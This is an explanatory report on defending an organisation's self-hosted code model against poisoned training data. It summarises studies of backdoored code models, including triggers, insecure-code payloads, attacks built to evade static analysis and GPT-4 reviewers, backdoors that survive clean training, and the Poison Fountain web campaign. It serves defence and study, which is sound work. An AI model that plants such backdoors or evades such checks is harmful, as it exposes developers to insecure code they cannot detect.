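# Protecting an organisation's own code model from poisoned training data

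## How an organisation builds its own code model, and where outsiders can reach it

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Programmers often use one through a provider's service, which sends their source code to the provider with each request. An organisation that cannot accept this can run a model on-premises, meaning on machines it controls. Some organisations also train the model further on their own code so it learns their libraries and coding habits.

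In a data poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned code model may suggest malware, insecure code, or code that works but is too obscure for a reviewer to understand easily.

Organisations usually host their own code models for privacy, and also for speed; *SynConfRoute* (2026), a study of completion with small code models, mentions both. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, published compressed versions of its completion model for users with the strictest privacy requirements, according to *Mellum* (2025). The projects vary widely in size. *Small, Fast, and Certain* describes a one-billion-parameter model for a single enterprise's chip designers. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a technology company that trained its own 92-billion-parameter model, refined it through several more rounds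 of training, and now provides it to more than 100,000 internal developers.

### From base weights to the editor

A project at IBM falls between these sizes. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) started from two models with eight billion parameters each, Meta's Llama and IBM's own Granite. The parameters of such already trained models are called base weights, and most organisations download them. They come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it scraped from the public web.

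The team then turned to private code. One of its two repositories held a database product with about 27,000 files and 13 million lines of C and C++. An automatic pipeline collected the code files, cut them into meaningful blocks (such as a function body or an argument list) and paired each block with the code before it. This gave 200,000 training pairs. Training on a smaller, chosen set like this is called fine-tuning. The team lists size, nesting depth, edit date and keywords as possible filters for the blocks, but not authorship.

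Other organisations arrange this stage differently. GitLab's *Self-hosted Model Fine-tuning* proposes adapters, small add-on sets of weights that training adjusts while the base weights stay frozen. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Google put a longer round of training on internal engineering data between pretraining and fine-tuning. The code is not always internal, either. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a corpus that mixes public and internal code from nearly ten million repositories.

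Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests by training it on examples of requests with good answers. IBM's team started from versions that had already been tuned this way, but an organisation that starts from a model that hasn't been does the tuning itself. The examples may come from staff, contractors, public datasets or another model.

The organisation then deploys the model. In the IBM project, a developer presses one key, without writing a prompt, and the model fills in the current block after about a second. An agent also reads files, calls tools and runs commands on its own. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes an on-premises cluster where downloadable GLM models drove a coding agent with full access to its tools. A developer using completion in an editor at least sees the code before it runs, whereas an agent with full access may run code that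 nobody has seen.

| Stage | Material | Outsiders who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Web pages and public repositories used in pretraining; the weight files themselves | Anyone who publishes a page or repository; anyone who uploads a model or adapter, or takes over the account of someone who does |
| Continued training on internal code | The organisation's repositories, including copied libraries; sometimes public repositories too | Authors of those libraries; outside contributors whose changes staff accept; owners of public repositories |
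| Instruction tuning | Requests paired with answers | Contractors; people who upload datasets or post on forums; whoever influenced a model that wrote the answers |
| Deployment in an editor | Open files and snippets retrieved from the repository | Authors of any outside code in those files |
| Deployment in an agent | The same, plus issue reports, web pages, package documentation and tool output | Anyone who can file an issue or publish a page or package |

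The material in the last two rows does not change the model's weights unless the organisation later trains on logs of the model-written code that developers kept.

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists the ways an outsider can try to get poisoned code into the training data: publishing a repository, offering changes to a popular project, posting snippets on developer forums, and inflating a repository's stars and copies so that collectors notice it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, point out that these methods take work and may still fail, since the people who assemble a dataset may never pick up the planted code. They consider a doctored copy of a whole dataset even less practical, because most practitioners take their datasets from a few well-known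 institutions.

### What on-premises hosting protects

Hosting a model on-premises keeps prompts, proprietary code and the model's answers inside the network, but it does not keep poisoned examples out. Staff bring them in when they download weights, clone repositories and import datasets, all with proper authorisation. A firewall would not normally block a text file of source code. After training, the attacker needs no connection to the model, because the model itself produces the harmful code inside the network.

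Training on clean internal data does not necessarily repair a poisoned base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. They then put the models through three more stages of training on clean data and turned them into agents that run shell commands. The largest model, with four billion parameters, still issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was something that occurs naturally in the user's request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read.

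That result is serious, but 0.1% of such a corpus is 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one outsider to place. The attack still had some effect at one two-hundredth of that amount, and other experiments that implanted simpler behaviours have needed only a few hundred documents.

Self-hosting gives the defender one advantage, because an organisation that holds the weights and the training data can examine both, while the customer of a closed service cannot.

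### Why a model learns a rare cue so cheaply

The agents in that experiment carried a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string, a topic, a coding style or a property such as length. The payload is the harmful code that the attacker wants the poisoned model to produce. Poisoning can also make a model worse in general, without a trigger, but ordinary testing is more likely to catch that.

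*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers quiz questions and gives its own answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. After poisoning, a short phrase in front of the question makes the model agree with the user. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly.

The reason lies in the training objective. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, a model with parameters $\theta$ has the loss

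$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all examples. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the answer or whether the code is safe.

An ordinary token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the summed training loss, while a payload token with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attribute backdoors to the slope of the logarithm, $1/p$, which grows without limit as the token's probability $p$ approaches zero. That overstates the effect somewhat. Models turn raw scores into probabilities with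 a function called softmax, so the push on the correct token's score is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. The push is still about a hundred times stronger for the payload token (0.999) than for the ordinary one (0.01).

When the cue is rare, hardly any other training examples counteract the poisoned ones, because ordinary examples do not contain the cue. If the poisoned examples always pair the same cue with the same payload, their effects on the model add up. The model can lower its loss on them by making the payload depend on the cue, while leaving its other predictions nearly unchanged.

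Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, on 46,680 examples of code repair. In one series of experiments, poisoning 0.1% of the examples (about 47) had practically no effect. When they poisoned 0.5% (about 233), the model produced the payload on 99% of the test inputs that contained the trigger. It scored 71.2 on clean inputs, compared with 71.5 for a model trained without poison, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct code.

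Clean scores sometimes fall further. Another of their models, trained on only 1,600 examples, lost 15 points at 2% poison and barely learned the backdoor. With large training sets, an attacker can succeed by poisoning a smaller percentage of the data. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor with 20 samples out of 454,451. Their model summarised code, and the backdoor made it output one fixed sentence, which is probably easier to learn than working code that fits its surroundings.

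Adding clean data can make a backdoor more reliable instead of diluting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that some small poisoned sets failed to produce a backdoor alone but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. When every example is poisoned, it is unclear which feature calls for the odd behaviour. Clean examples remove the ambiguity because they share every feature except the trigger. A reviewer who judges training examples one at a time can therefore underestimate what the whole set will teach the model.

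### Three neighbouring threats

With poisoned data, the organisation's own training run, or that of its supplier, creates the bad behaviour. Nobody has to break into anything.

Tampered weights already contain the malicious behaviour when the organisation receives them. Someone has altered the parameters, by training or direct editing, and passed the result on as an ordinary model or adapter. Poisoned training data can produce the same backdoor, but with tampered weights the organisation has no poisoned examples to look for, so filtering its own training data cannot help.

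A model file can also carry conventional malware, which runs when a program loads the file. Microsoft distinguishes this from hidden behaviour in the weights and recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from a software security non-profit, makes the same distinction. A malware scan may correctly pass a backdoored model, because the file contains only numbers.

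Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a prompt, does not change the model's weights. An agent reads a web page or a code comment that contains an instruction and follows it, and the behaviour stops once the text is removed. Prompt injection can be confused with a backdoor because a backdoor's trigger can also arrive in a web page or a proposed code change. But an injected instruction has to state what the attacker wants, whereas a trigger can look meaningless or ordinary.

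### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate training files and an outsider has poisoned 20 of them. A scanner flags 15 of the poisoned files and 100 of the 9,980 clean ones. Its false negative rate, the share of poisoned files it misses, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean files it wrongly flags, is 100 out of 9,980, or about 1%. The company trains a model on the unflagged files and tests it on 50 prompts that contain the trigger. The model produces the payload on 40 of them, so the attack success rate, the share of targeted prompts on which the payload appears, is 80%.

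Even with a false positive rate of 1%, only 15 of the 115 flagged files are poisoned, so about seven in eight of the files a reviewer opens are clean. On a corpus of ten million files, the same rate produces about 100,000 false alarms.

Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries yields the payload. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the rate under this rule would be about 48%. This measure suits an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it overstates the risk of a single suggestion.

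Researchers can measure an attack's success because they planted the trigger, but a defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is, and a poisoned model appears healthy when tested without it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker to plan for is an outsider who can add or alter material but does not run the organisation's training. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, say the standard assumption in the field is a narrower one, in which the attacker contributes training samples and controls nothing else. Hu and colleagues' attacker did not even know the model's architecture. A stranger who uploads tampered weights also fits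 the broader description, because he ran his own training but not the organisation's. An employee with access to the training machines does not fit it and requires different controls.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) observes that this attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model, and that defenders can adapt the inspection to what they find.

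## Poisoned repositories in a fine-tuning set: the code-completion experiments

An outsider who can contribute training files but controls nothing else can start by publishing a repository and waiting for somebody to train on it. Between 2020 and 2024, several research teams tested what such files could do to a code model. Most collected Python code from GitHub, added poisoned files, trained a completion model on the mixture and counted how often it suggested insecure code. Those models are small and long superseded, so the percentages below are of historical interest only. The findings about checking training data remain more relevant because many of the same scanners are still in everyday use.

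### Outdated settings in an autocompleter

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues trained two completion models on 2,800 of the most popular Python repositories. One was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. The other was their own version of Pythia, a design Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor.

The team wanted these models to recommend three insecure settings. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext, which reveals patterns in the data. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete secure-connection protocol with known vulnerabilities. The third was a low iteration count, meaning too few rounds of hashing when a program derives an encryption key from a password, which makes the password easier to guess. Each payload is a single word or number, and programmers already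 make all three mistakes on their own.

Most of the attacks used between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files. The trigger was the point in a program where the developer has to pick the setting, rather than a secret phrase. At such points, poisoning raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 ranked ECB first from 0% to 100%. The share rose from 2.2% to 90.5% for SSLv3 and from 0.6% to 77.4% for a low iteration count. Pythia was harder to poison. It ranked SSLv3 first in 39.5% of cases, up from zero, but still never ranked ECB first.

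The usual accuracy test showed no damage. GPT-2's five best suggestions included the right one about 93% of the time, with or without poison. But in a narrower test on other, harmless settings from the same security libraries, the share of correct top suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for the connection library and from 60% to 50% for the encryption library. Averaging over ordinary code hides such a drop, so a defender would learn more from a separate test on code that calls encryption and network libraries.

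Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the bad suggestion to one project by tying it to text characteristic of that project's files. This took 6,000 poisoned files for GPT-2. The model then ranked the insecure option first in 38% to 50% of cases inside the targeted project, but also in 22% to 25% of cases elsewhere. An attacker who targets a single company this way should expect to affect other users of the same data, and one of them may notice.

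### Files that the scanners passed

The poisoned files in that experiment contained the insecure setting openly. Static analysis, which automatically checks code for known faults without running it, is good at finding such settings. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) poisoned files by the older method and checked them with one published scanner rule, which flagged every file. They then designed two attacks, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, whose poisoned files such scanners miss.

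Their main model was CodeGen, a downloadable model from the software company Salesforce, in a version with 350 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The payloads were four familiar weaknesses:

- cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that a visitor has typed into it
- path traversal, where a user can fetch files from outside the intended folder
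- unsafe deserialisation, where loading a data file can run commands
- SQL injection, where text from a user can change a database query

The team counted a prompt as a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. Across the four weaknesses and three epochs (passes through the training data), the older method succeeded on an average of 41.9% of unseen prompts and COVERT on 41.3%, so getting past the scanner barely reduced the attack's success rate.

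A plain text search would still find COVERT's files if the defender knew which insecure code to look for. Aghakhani and colleagues built TrojanPuzzle to evade that search as well. Its success rate was only 20.4% with ten suggestions per prompt, but rose to 38.5% with 50.

The trigger was again an ordinary coding situation, so there is no separate rate without it, and the fair comparison is with the unpoisoned base model. Given ten tries, that model wrote the insecure code on 12.5% of the path traversal prompts, 2.5% of the SQL injection prompts and none of the others, an average of just under 4%.

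Adding more clean data did little to weaken the attacks. When the team kept the same 160 poisoned files but doubled the training set to 160,000 files, the older method's success rate fell from 41.9% to 36.3% and TrojanPuzzle's from 20.4% to 20.0%. For path traversal, they tripled the set and found no significant difference. The number of poisoned files evidently mattered more than their share, which Souly and colleagues reported more generally in 2025. Longer training weakened the attacks, which surprised the team. In the path traversal trial, the older method's success rate dropped from 72.5% after two epochs to 45% after ten, which would still be a serious threat.

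Ordinary coding scores were no use for detecting the poisoning. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the poisoned small models solved about 14.6% within 50 attempts after three epochs, while a cleanly fine-tuned one solved 17.7%, a difference of five problems. With a larger CodeGen of 2.7 billion parameters, the poisoned models scored about three points higher than the clean one.

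The one good check left against COVERT and TrojanPuzzle is static analysis of the code a poisoned model writes into a developer's file, where the payload appears as ordinary insecure code. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed CodeBreaker, the attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, to evade that check too. They used GPT-4 to reword the payload itself, so that scanners missed it in both the poisoned training files and the code the model later suggested.

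The experiments again used the small CodeGen model, with 160 planted files among 80,000. Of the planted files, 140 contained the payload and 20 were harmless. The experiments also included the earlier attacks, run under the same conditions. In one series the trigger was a fixed phrase, so the results with and without it can be compared. The table gives the share of 400 suggestions (ten for each of 40 prompts) that contained a cross-site scripting payload, as a range over three epochs. The CodeBreaker row is for the version designed to pass static analysis.

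| Attack | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Does static analysis find the payload in the training files? | And in the model's suggestions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method (Schuster and colleagues) | 38.5–40.5% | 0.8–1.8% | Yes | Yes |
| COVERT | 6.3–8.0% | 0% | No | Yes |
| TrojanPuzzle | 3.5–11.3% | 0.3–0.8% | No | Yes |
| CodeBreaker | 30.8–44.5% | 0–0.5% | No | No |

These rates are per suggestion. CodeBreaker's rate is higher when counted per prompt. After one epoch, 25 of the 40 prompts (62.5%) produced at least one insecure suggestion out of ten.

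COVERT did far worse here than in the tests by its inventors, Aghakhani and colleagues, where it matched the older method. The choice of cross-site scripting as the weakness may be part of the reason. It was also the hardest of the four weaknesses in their tests, which they attributed to rarity. They found their scripting payload only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, against 504 times for the path traversal payload. It seems easier to reinforce an insecure pattern that a model has already learned than to introduce a new one.

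Yan and colleagues also tried lines of ordinary code as triggers. These worked about as well as the phrase, but the backdoor leaked: between 2.5% and 18% of the suggestions from that version of CodeBreaker were insecure even without the trigger. Ordinary testing could catch a leak of this size. If each suggestion had an independent 4% chance of containing the payload, there would be a 98% chance of finding at least one payload in 100 suggestions of the right kind. But the tester would still have to recognise it, which the rewording is meant to prevent. And with the fixed phrase as trigger, the leak in the table disappeared after the second epoch.

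To measure how well the rewording evaded scanners, the team tested 15 types of weakness against five static analysis tools and against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as reviewers. Most reworded samples passed, but CodeQL, which had played no part in the rewording, caught 38% of the versions of one weakness. Of 30 payloads reworded to get past GPT-4, Google's Gemini Advanced caught five and Meta's Llama 3 caught one. So a scanner that the attacker did not test against is still of some use. Making a scanner stricter risks more false alarms, however, since GPT-4 wrongly flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used the same language features as some of the reworded payloads.

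Attackers also faced a trade-off. Payloads that had to get past GPT-4 generally differed more from the original code than those that only had to get past static analysis, which should give a careful human reader more to notice. GPT-4 is much worse than current models at reading code, so its failures here are weak evidence of what a reviewing model would miss in 2026, though attackers have the newer models too.

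CodeBreaker did not harm general performance. After three epochs, the average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts code) on 10,000 unseen files was between 2.84 and 2.88, compared with 2.88 for clean fine-tuning. HumanEval scores did not suffer either.

In a laboratory study, ten programmers used the poisoned model for one task. Nine accepted at least one of two insecure pieces of code, and the tenth edited the suggestion but left the insecure parts in. Six had security experience. The sample is too small to estimate how often programmers accept insecure suggestions, and participants may not have treated a laboratory exercise like production code.

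### Poisoning without a trigger

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2024), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues studied models that write short pieces of Python from an English description. They started with training examples that paired a description with safe code. In some of these, they replaced the code with an insecure version that does the same job, without changing the description or adding a trigger. The replacements covered 24 types of weakness in three groups: unchecked user input, insecure configuration and poor protection of data.

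The training set was so small that 20 poisoned examples made up 2.9% of it. After training on it, two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and the 220-million-parameter CodeT5+, wrote insecure code for 12% to 41% of the test descriptions, depending on the model and the group of weaknesses. An older type of model without pretraining did so for 6% to 9%. With up to 40 poisoned examples (5.8%), the highest rate was about 81%. Without poisoned examples, the rate was zero for all three models. Each rate is based on 33 or 34 descriptions, so a single answer changes it by about three points.

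The quality of the pre-trained models' code showed no statistically significant change after poisoning. However, Cotroneo and colleagues measured quality by how closely the text of an answer matched a reference answer. This is a crude measure, because code can resemble the reference and still fail to run.

Because the attack uses no trigger, the poisoned files share no rare string and the finished model has no hidden cue to reconstruct, so methods that depend on either cannot detect it. A planted example also looks the same as an honest mistake. The 504 uses of the path traversal payload found in public repositories were presumably innocent, but a model still learns from them. Defenders therefore need to keep insecure code out of the training set, whatever its origin.

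A model poisoned in this way is easier to detect in one respect, because it produces insecure code in response to ordinary requests. An organisation could give the same few hundred security-sensitive prompts to the base model and to its fine-tuned model and compare the answers. If a weakness is much more common in the fine-tuned model's answers, the fine-tuning data are the likely source. The comparison would not reveal a flaw already in the base model, and it would almost certainly miss a backdoor like the one in CodeBreaker that is triggered by a fixed phrase, which produced at most two insecure suggestions in 400 when the phrase was absent.

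Static analysis is hard to apply to the training data because, as Cotroneo and colleagues point out, the usual tools expect complete programs, while datasets for code generation often consist of fragments. They had to inspect every generated snippet by hand. An organisation that builds its own dataset from whole repositories can avoid some of this difficulty by scanning the files before it cuts them into training examples.

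### Cleaning up after the fact

Two of the teams also tested existing defences against their own attacks. Schuster and colleagues tried two methods that look for poisoned files by the unusual activity they cause inside the model. They calibrated both methods on the attacker's files, which no real defender would have. The methods still wrongly flagged 18% to 90% of the clean files, depending on the attack and the model.

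Fine-pruning did better. It removes the parts of the network that respond least to clean code, then trains the rest on a small trusted set. After this repair, the poisoned GPT-2 ranked ECB first in none of the cases, down from 100%, and SSLv3 first in 0.1%, down from 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by about two points. Pythia's accuracy fell by seven points, and it still ranked SSLv3 first in 7.3% of cases.

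Aghakhani and colleagues got weaker results on CodeGen, where they pruned a much smaller part of the network. The older method's success rate on path traversal fell from 80% to 70% after pruning and three epochs on 10,000 clean files, and to 55% after ten epochs. When they added ten poisoned files to the 10,000, the rate was still 80% after three epochs. An organisation that uses a trusted set to repair its model therefore has to know where every file in the set came from, and cannot just take another sample from the same public source.

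### How close this comes to a real attack

All of these attacks assume that the victim collects the attacker's files. The usual justification is that an attacker can make a repository look popular. People who assemble code datasets often keep only repositories with many stars, which are public bookmarks on GitHub. According to Schuster and colleagues, 600 stars were enough in 2020 to put a repository among the top 5,000 in Python. Any account can give stars, and several websites offered them for sale along with other signs of popularity. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024), a position paper without experiments, bases its outsider scenario on the same weakness.

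A star count is a poor reason to trust a file, because it measures attention, which outsiders can fake, and doesn't show who wrote the code or whether anyone reviewed it. Filtering by size is not much better. The smallest poisoned set in the 2020 experiment would have made a repository bigger than about 98% of the others, but repositories of that size supplied about 42% of all the lines in the training data, so dropping them would lose a great deal of good code.

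Still, these studies put the poisoned files straight into the training set, which favours the attacker. None tested whether a collector would take a repository with inflated popularity. Yan and colleagues, for example, drew their clean files at random from a pool of about 432,000, then added 160 poisoned files. If the poisoned files had gone through the same draw, the attacker would have needed roughly 870 of them in the pool for 160 to be selected.

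Other choices flatter the attacker as well:

- Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 files for COVERT and the older method by copying ten files 16 times each. Removing exact duplicates, a routine cleaning step, would have left ten. (A real attacker could write more varied files, which the team thinks might work better anyway.)
- Both CodeGen studies tried three settings for the randomness of the model's output and reported the highest success rate. A deployed tool normally runs at one setting, which the attacker doesn't choose.
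- Cotroneo and colleagues replaced safe examples with insecure ones. An outsider who publishes a new repository can only add, so the safe examples stay in the data and pull the other way.

Some limits of these experiments may make the threat look smaller than it is. The three completion studies each used only three or four weaknesses, all known kinds of insecure Python code, and none tested outright malware. A more capable model than CodeGen can also write longer and more intricate payloads.

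The effect of model size is hard to judge from these experiments. The older method's success rate fell from 41.9% on the CodeGen model with 350 million parameters to 35.4% on the one with 2.7 billion, but Cotroneo and colleagues found the more modern of their models easier to poison. Neither comparison includes models as large as those IBM adapted.

These studies apply most directly to organisations that mix public repositories into their fine-tuning data. Such an organisation can reduce the risk by choosing repositories that its staff already know and maintain a relationship with, regardless of star count. An organisation that fine-tunes only on internal code does not select repositories by popularity, so a stranger's code can reach the fine-tuning set only if staff have copied it into the internal code.

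Work from 2026 has most changed the risk assessment for base weights, whose makers did train on public code. The completion experiments assumed that the victim collects the poisoned files itself. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived from pretraining into the finished agents, so an organisation also has to consider files that someone else collected before it downloaded the model.

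## Poisoned pages on the open web: the 250-document study and the Poison Fountain campaign

Nobody can read all the text that goes into a base model, but the volume of text used to look like a protection against poisoning. Researchers usually stated the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. If the percentage needed is fixed, an attacker needs a hundred times more poisoned text for a model trained on a hundred times more data, and a stranger with a few hundred web pages cannot poison a large model.

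A study from October 2025 undermined this assumption. Souly and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

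### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

The backdoor made the models write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is how much less probable the model's text became with the trigger present. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed.

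A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and the largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest and learned the backdoor about equally well. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with shell agents, the smallest dose that still had some effect was about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in the 250 documents.

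Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples in it. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The team warns that many other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this one is a summary of their measurements and not a law, but it does show that a hundredfold increase in data helped little.

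The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made a much bigger difference. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest to succeed more than 80% of the time. An organisation that does its own fine-tuning can choose a lower rate, though this presumably slows the learning of good examples too.

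A percentage is therefore a poor way to set a tolerance for doubtful material. If a company crawls ten million pages and allows 0.01% of them to be doubtful, it accepts 1,000 doubtful pages, four times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

### What the 250 documents do not settle

Gibberish is about the easiest thing a model can learn to produce. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, and they did not test a backdoor that writes insecure code. They did try one other behaviour in pretraining, a switch from English to German, using a model from Pythia, a family of open research models unrelated to the autocompleter of the same name. In one version of the experiment, the backdoor worked reliably after four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, or about 4,100 samples. The team's other tests showed that concentrating the poison like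 this is inefficient, so the 4,100 samples and the 250 documents aren't directly comparable. Still, 250 is a result for one behaviour under one set of conditions, and the study's finding was that the number needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their training data grew.

The number could be higher or lower for insecure code. The CodeGen attacks described earlier needed only 160 files, but those files went into fine-tuning.

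Two other conditions of the study matter for anyone who downloads weights. Makers of small downloadable models often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, while the study went no higher than 40, and only with its two smaller models. The team also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get them past a crawler and several filters.

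### How clean training weakened the backdoor

Most organisations train a downloaded model further on material they trust, and Souly and colleagues give some reason to think this helps. They fed five poisoned batches to a Pythia model near the end of its pretraining, then finished the original schedule, about a thousand more steps, on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end. In the Llama experiments, the rate dropped almost to zero when about 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones.

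A small number of targeted examples did more. The team had poisoned GPT-3.5 to answer in German, and 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. In the Pythia model, 2,000 such examples cut it to nearly zero. But the team knew which behaviour to correct, which a defender usually doesn't. Examples of secure code might work the same way against common weaknesses, and this would be worth testing.

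Clean training also made testers less likely to find the backdoor by accident. Right after the poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped these false reactions, but the real trigger kept working.

None of this is a reliable cure. Souly and colleagues did not show that any of their backdoors would survive realistic later training, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three clean training stages.

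### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) kept the data the same across models. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100 examples) were poisoned. Like many organisations, they trained adapters.

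One of the three datasets contained a code backdoor. It was meant to train the model to write safe code for web applications unless the prompt mentioned a certain year, and to add a cross-site scripting flaw when it did. The other two datasets taught models to comply with harmful requests and to give politically slanted answers.

Across the experiments, larger models learned the bad behaviour from fewer exposures. For the code backdoor, however, Bowen and colleagues call their evidence "inconclusive but suggestive". Google's Gemma 2 series was probably an exception, with the larger versions learning less.

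The older code-completion studies are also inconclusive about whether larger models are harder to poison. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, the larger CodeGen model was slightly harder to poison than the smaller one. Yan and colleagues tried three versions of their attack on the same two models. The larger model gave at least one insecure suggestion on 20, 23 and 16 of 40 prompts, respectively, and the smaller one on 18, 19 and 18.

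So there is fairly good evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning in general, but only weak evidence that this holds for insecure code. Either way, an organisation should not choose a larger model in the hope that its size will reduce the effect of poisoned data.

### Poison Fountain

The poisoning described so far took place in laboratories. In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose members try to poison AI models by urging website owners to feed faulty data to crawlers, the programs that download web pages automatically. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that an insider told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies and that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the group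 writes that it wants to damage machine intelligence, which it regards as a threat to the human species.

Later evidence points to a smaller operation than that account suggests. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the campaign's Reddit forum as part of a broader survey of online opposition to AI. It reports that the developer of the web service runs it, set up the forum in February 2026 and wrote 53.6% of the posts with an identifiable author. Others may well be helping, but most forum participants promote, discuss or question the service rather than build it.

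When a participating website recognises a crawler, it forwards the crawler's request to the service, which generates a new response each time. A person who opens the same address in a browser would normally get the real page, so staff who check a source this way may see nothing wrong. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on participating websites without any action by their owners.

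Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026. About half were code and half were text, most of it in the style of technical documentation. Three members of the team examined a sample by hand. Of the 164 code files, 66.5% had at least one defect, 57.9% misused a real programming interface, and 56.7% contained broken logic. One program saves an empty value when there is data to save, and tries to save the data when there is none. The rates for text were similar.

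Filters that judge the form of a file let nearly all of this code through. The team reproduced the cleaning steps used for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the audited files that passed, 65.2% were defective, hardly less than before filtering. Language models weren't reliable substitutes for human reviewers. Six models given the same written criteria agreed with the human reviewers at 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92.

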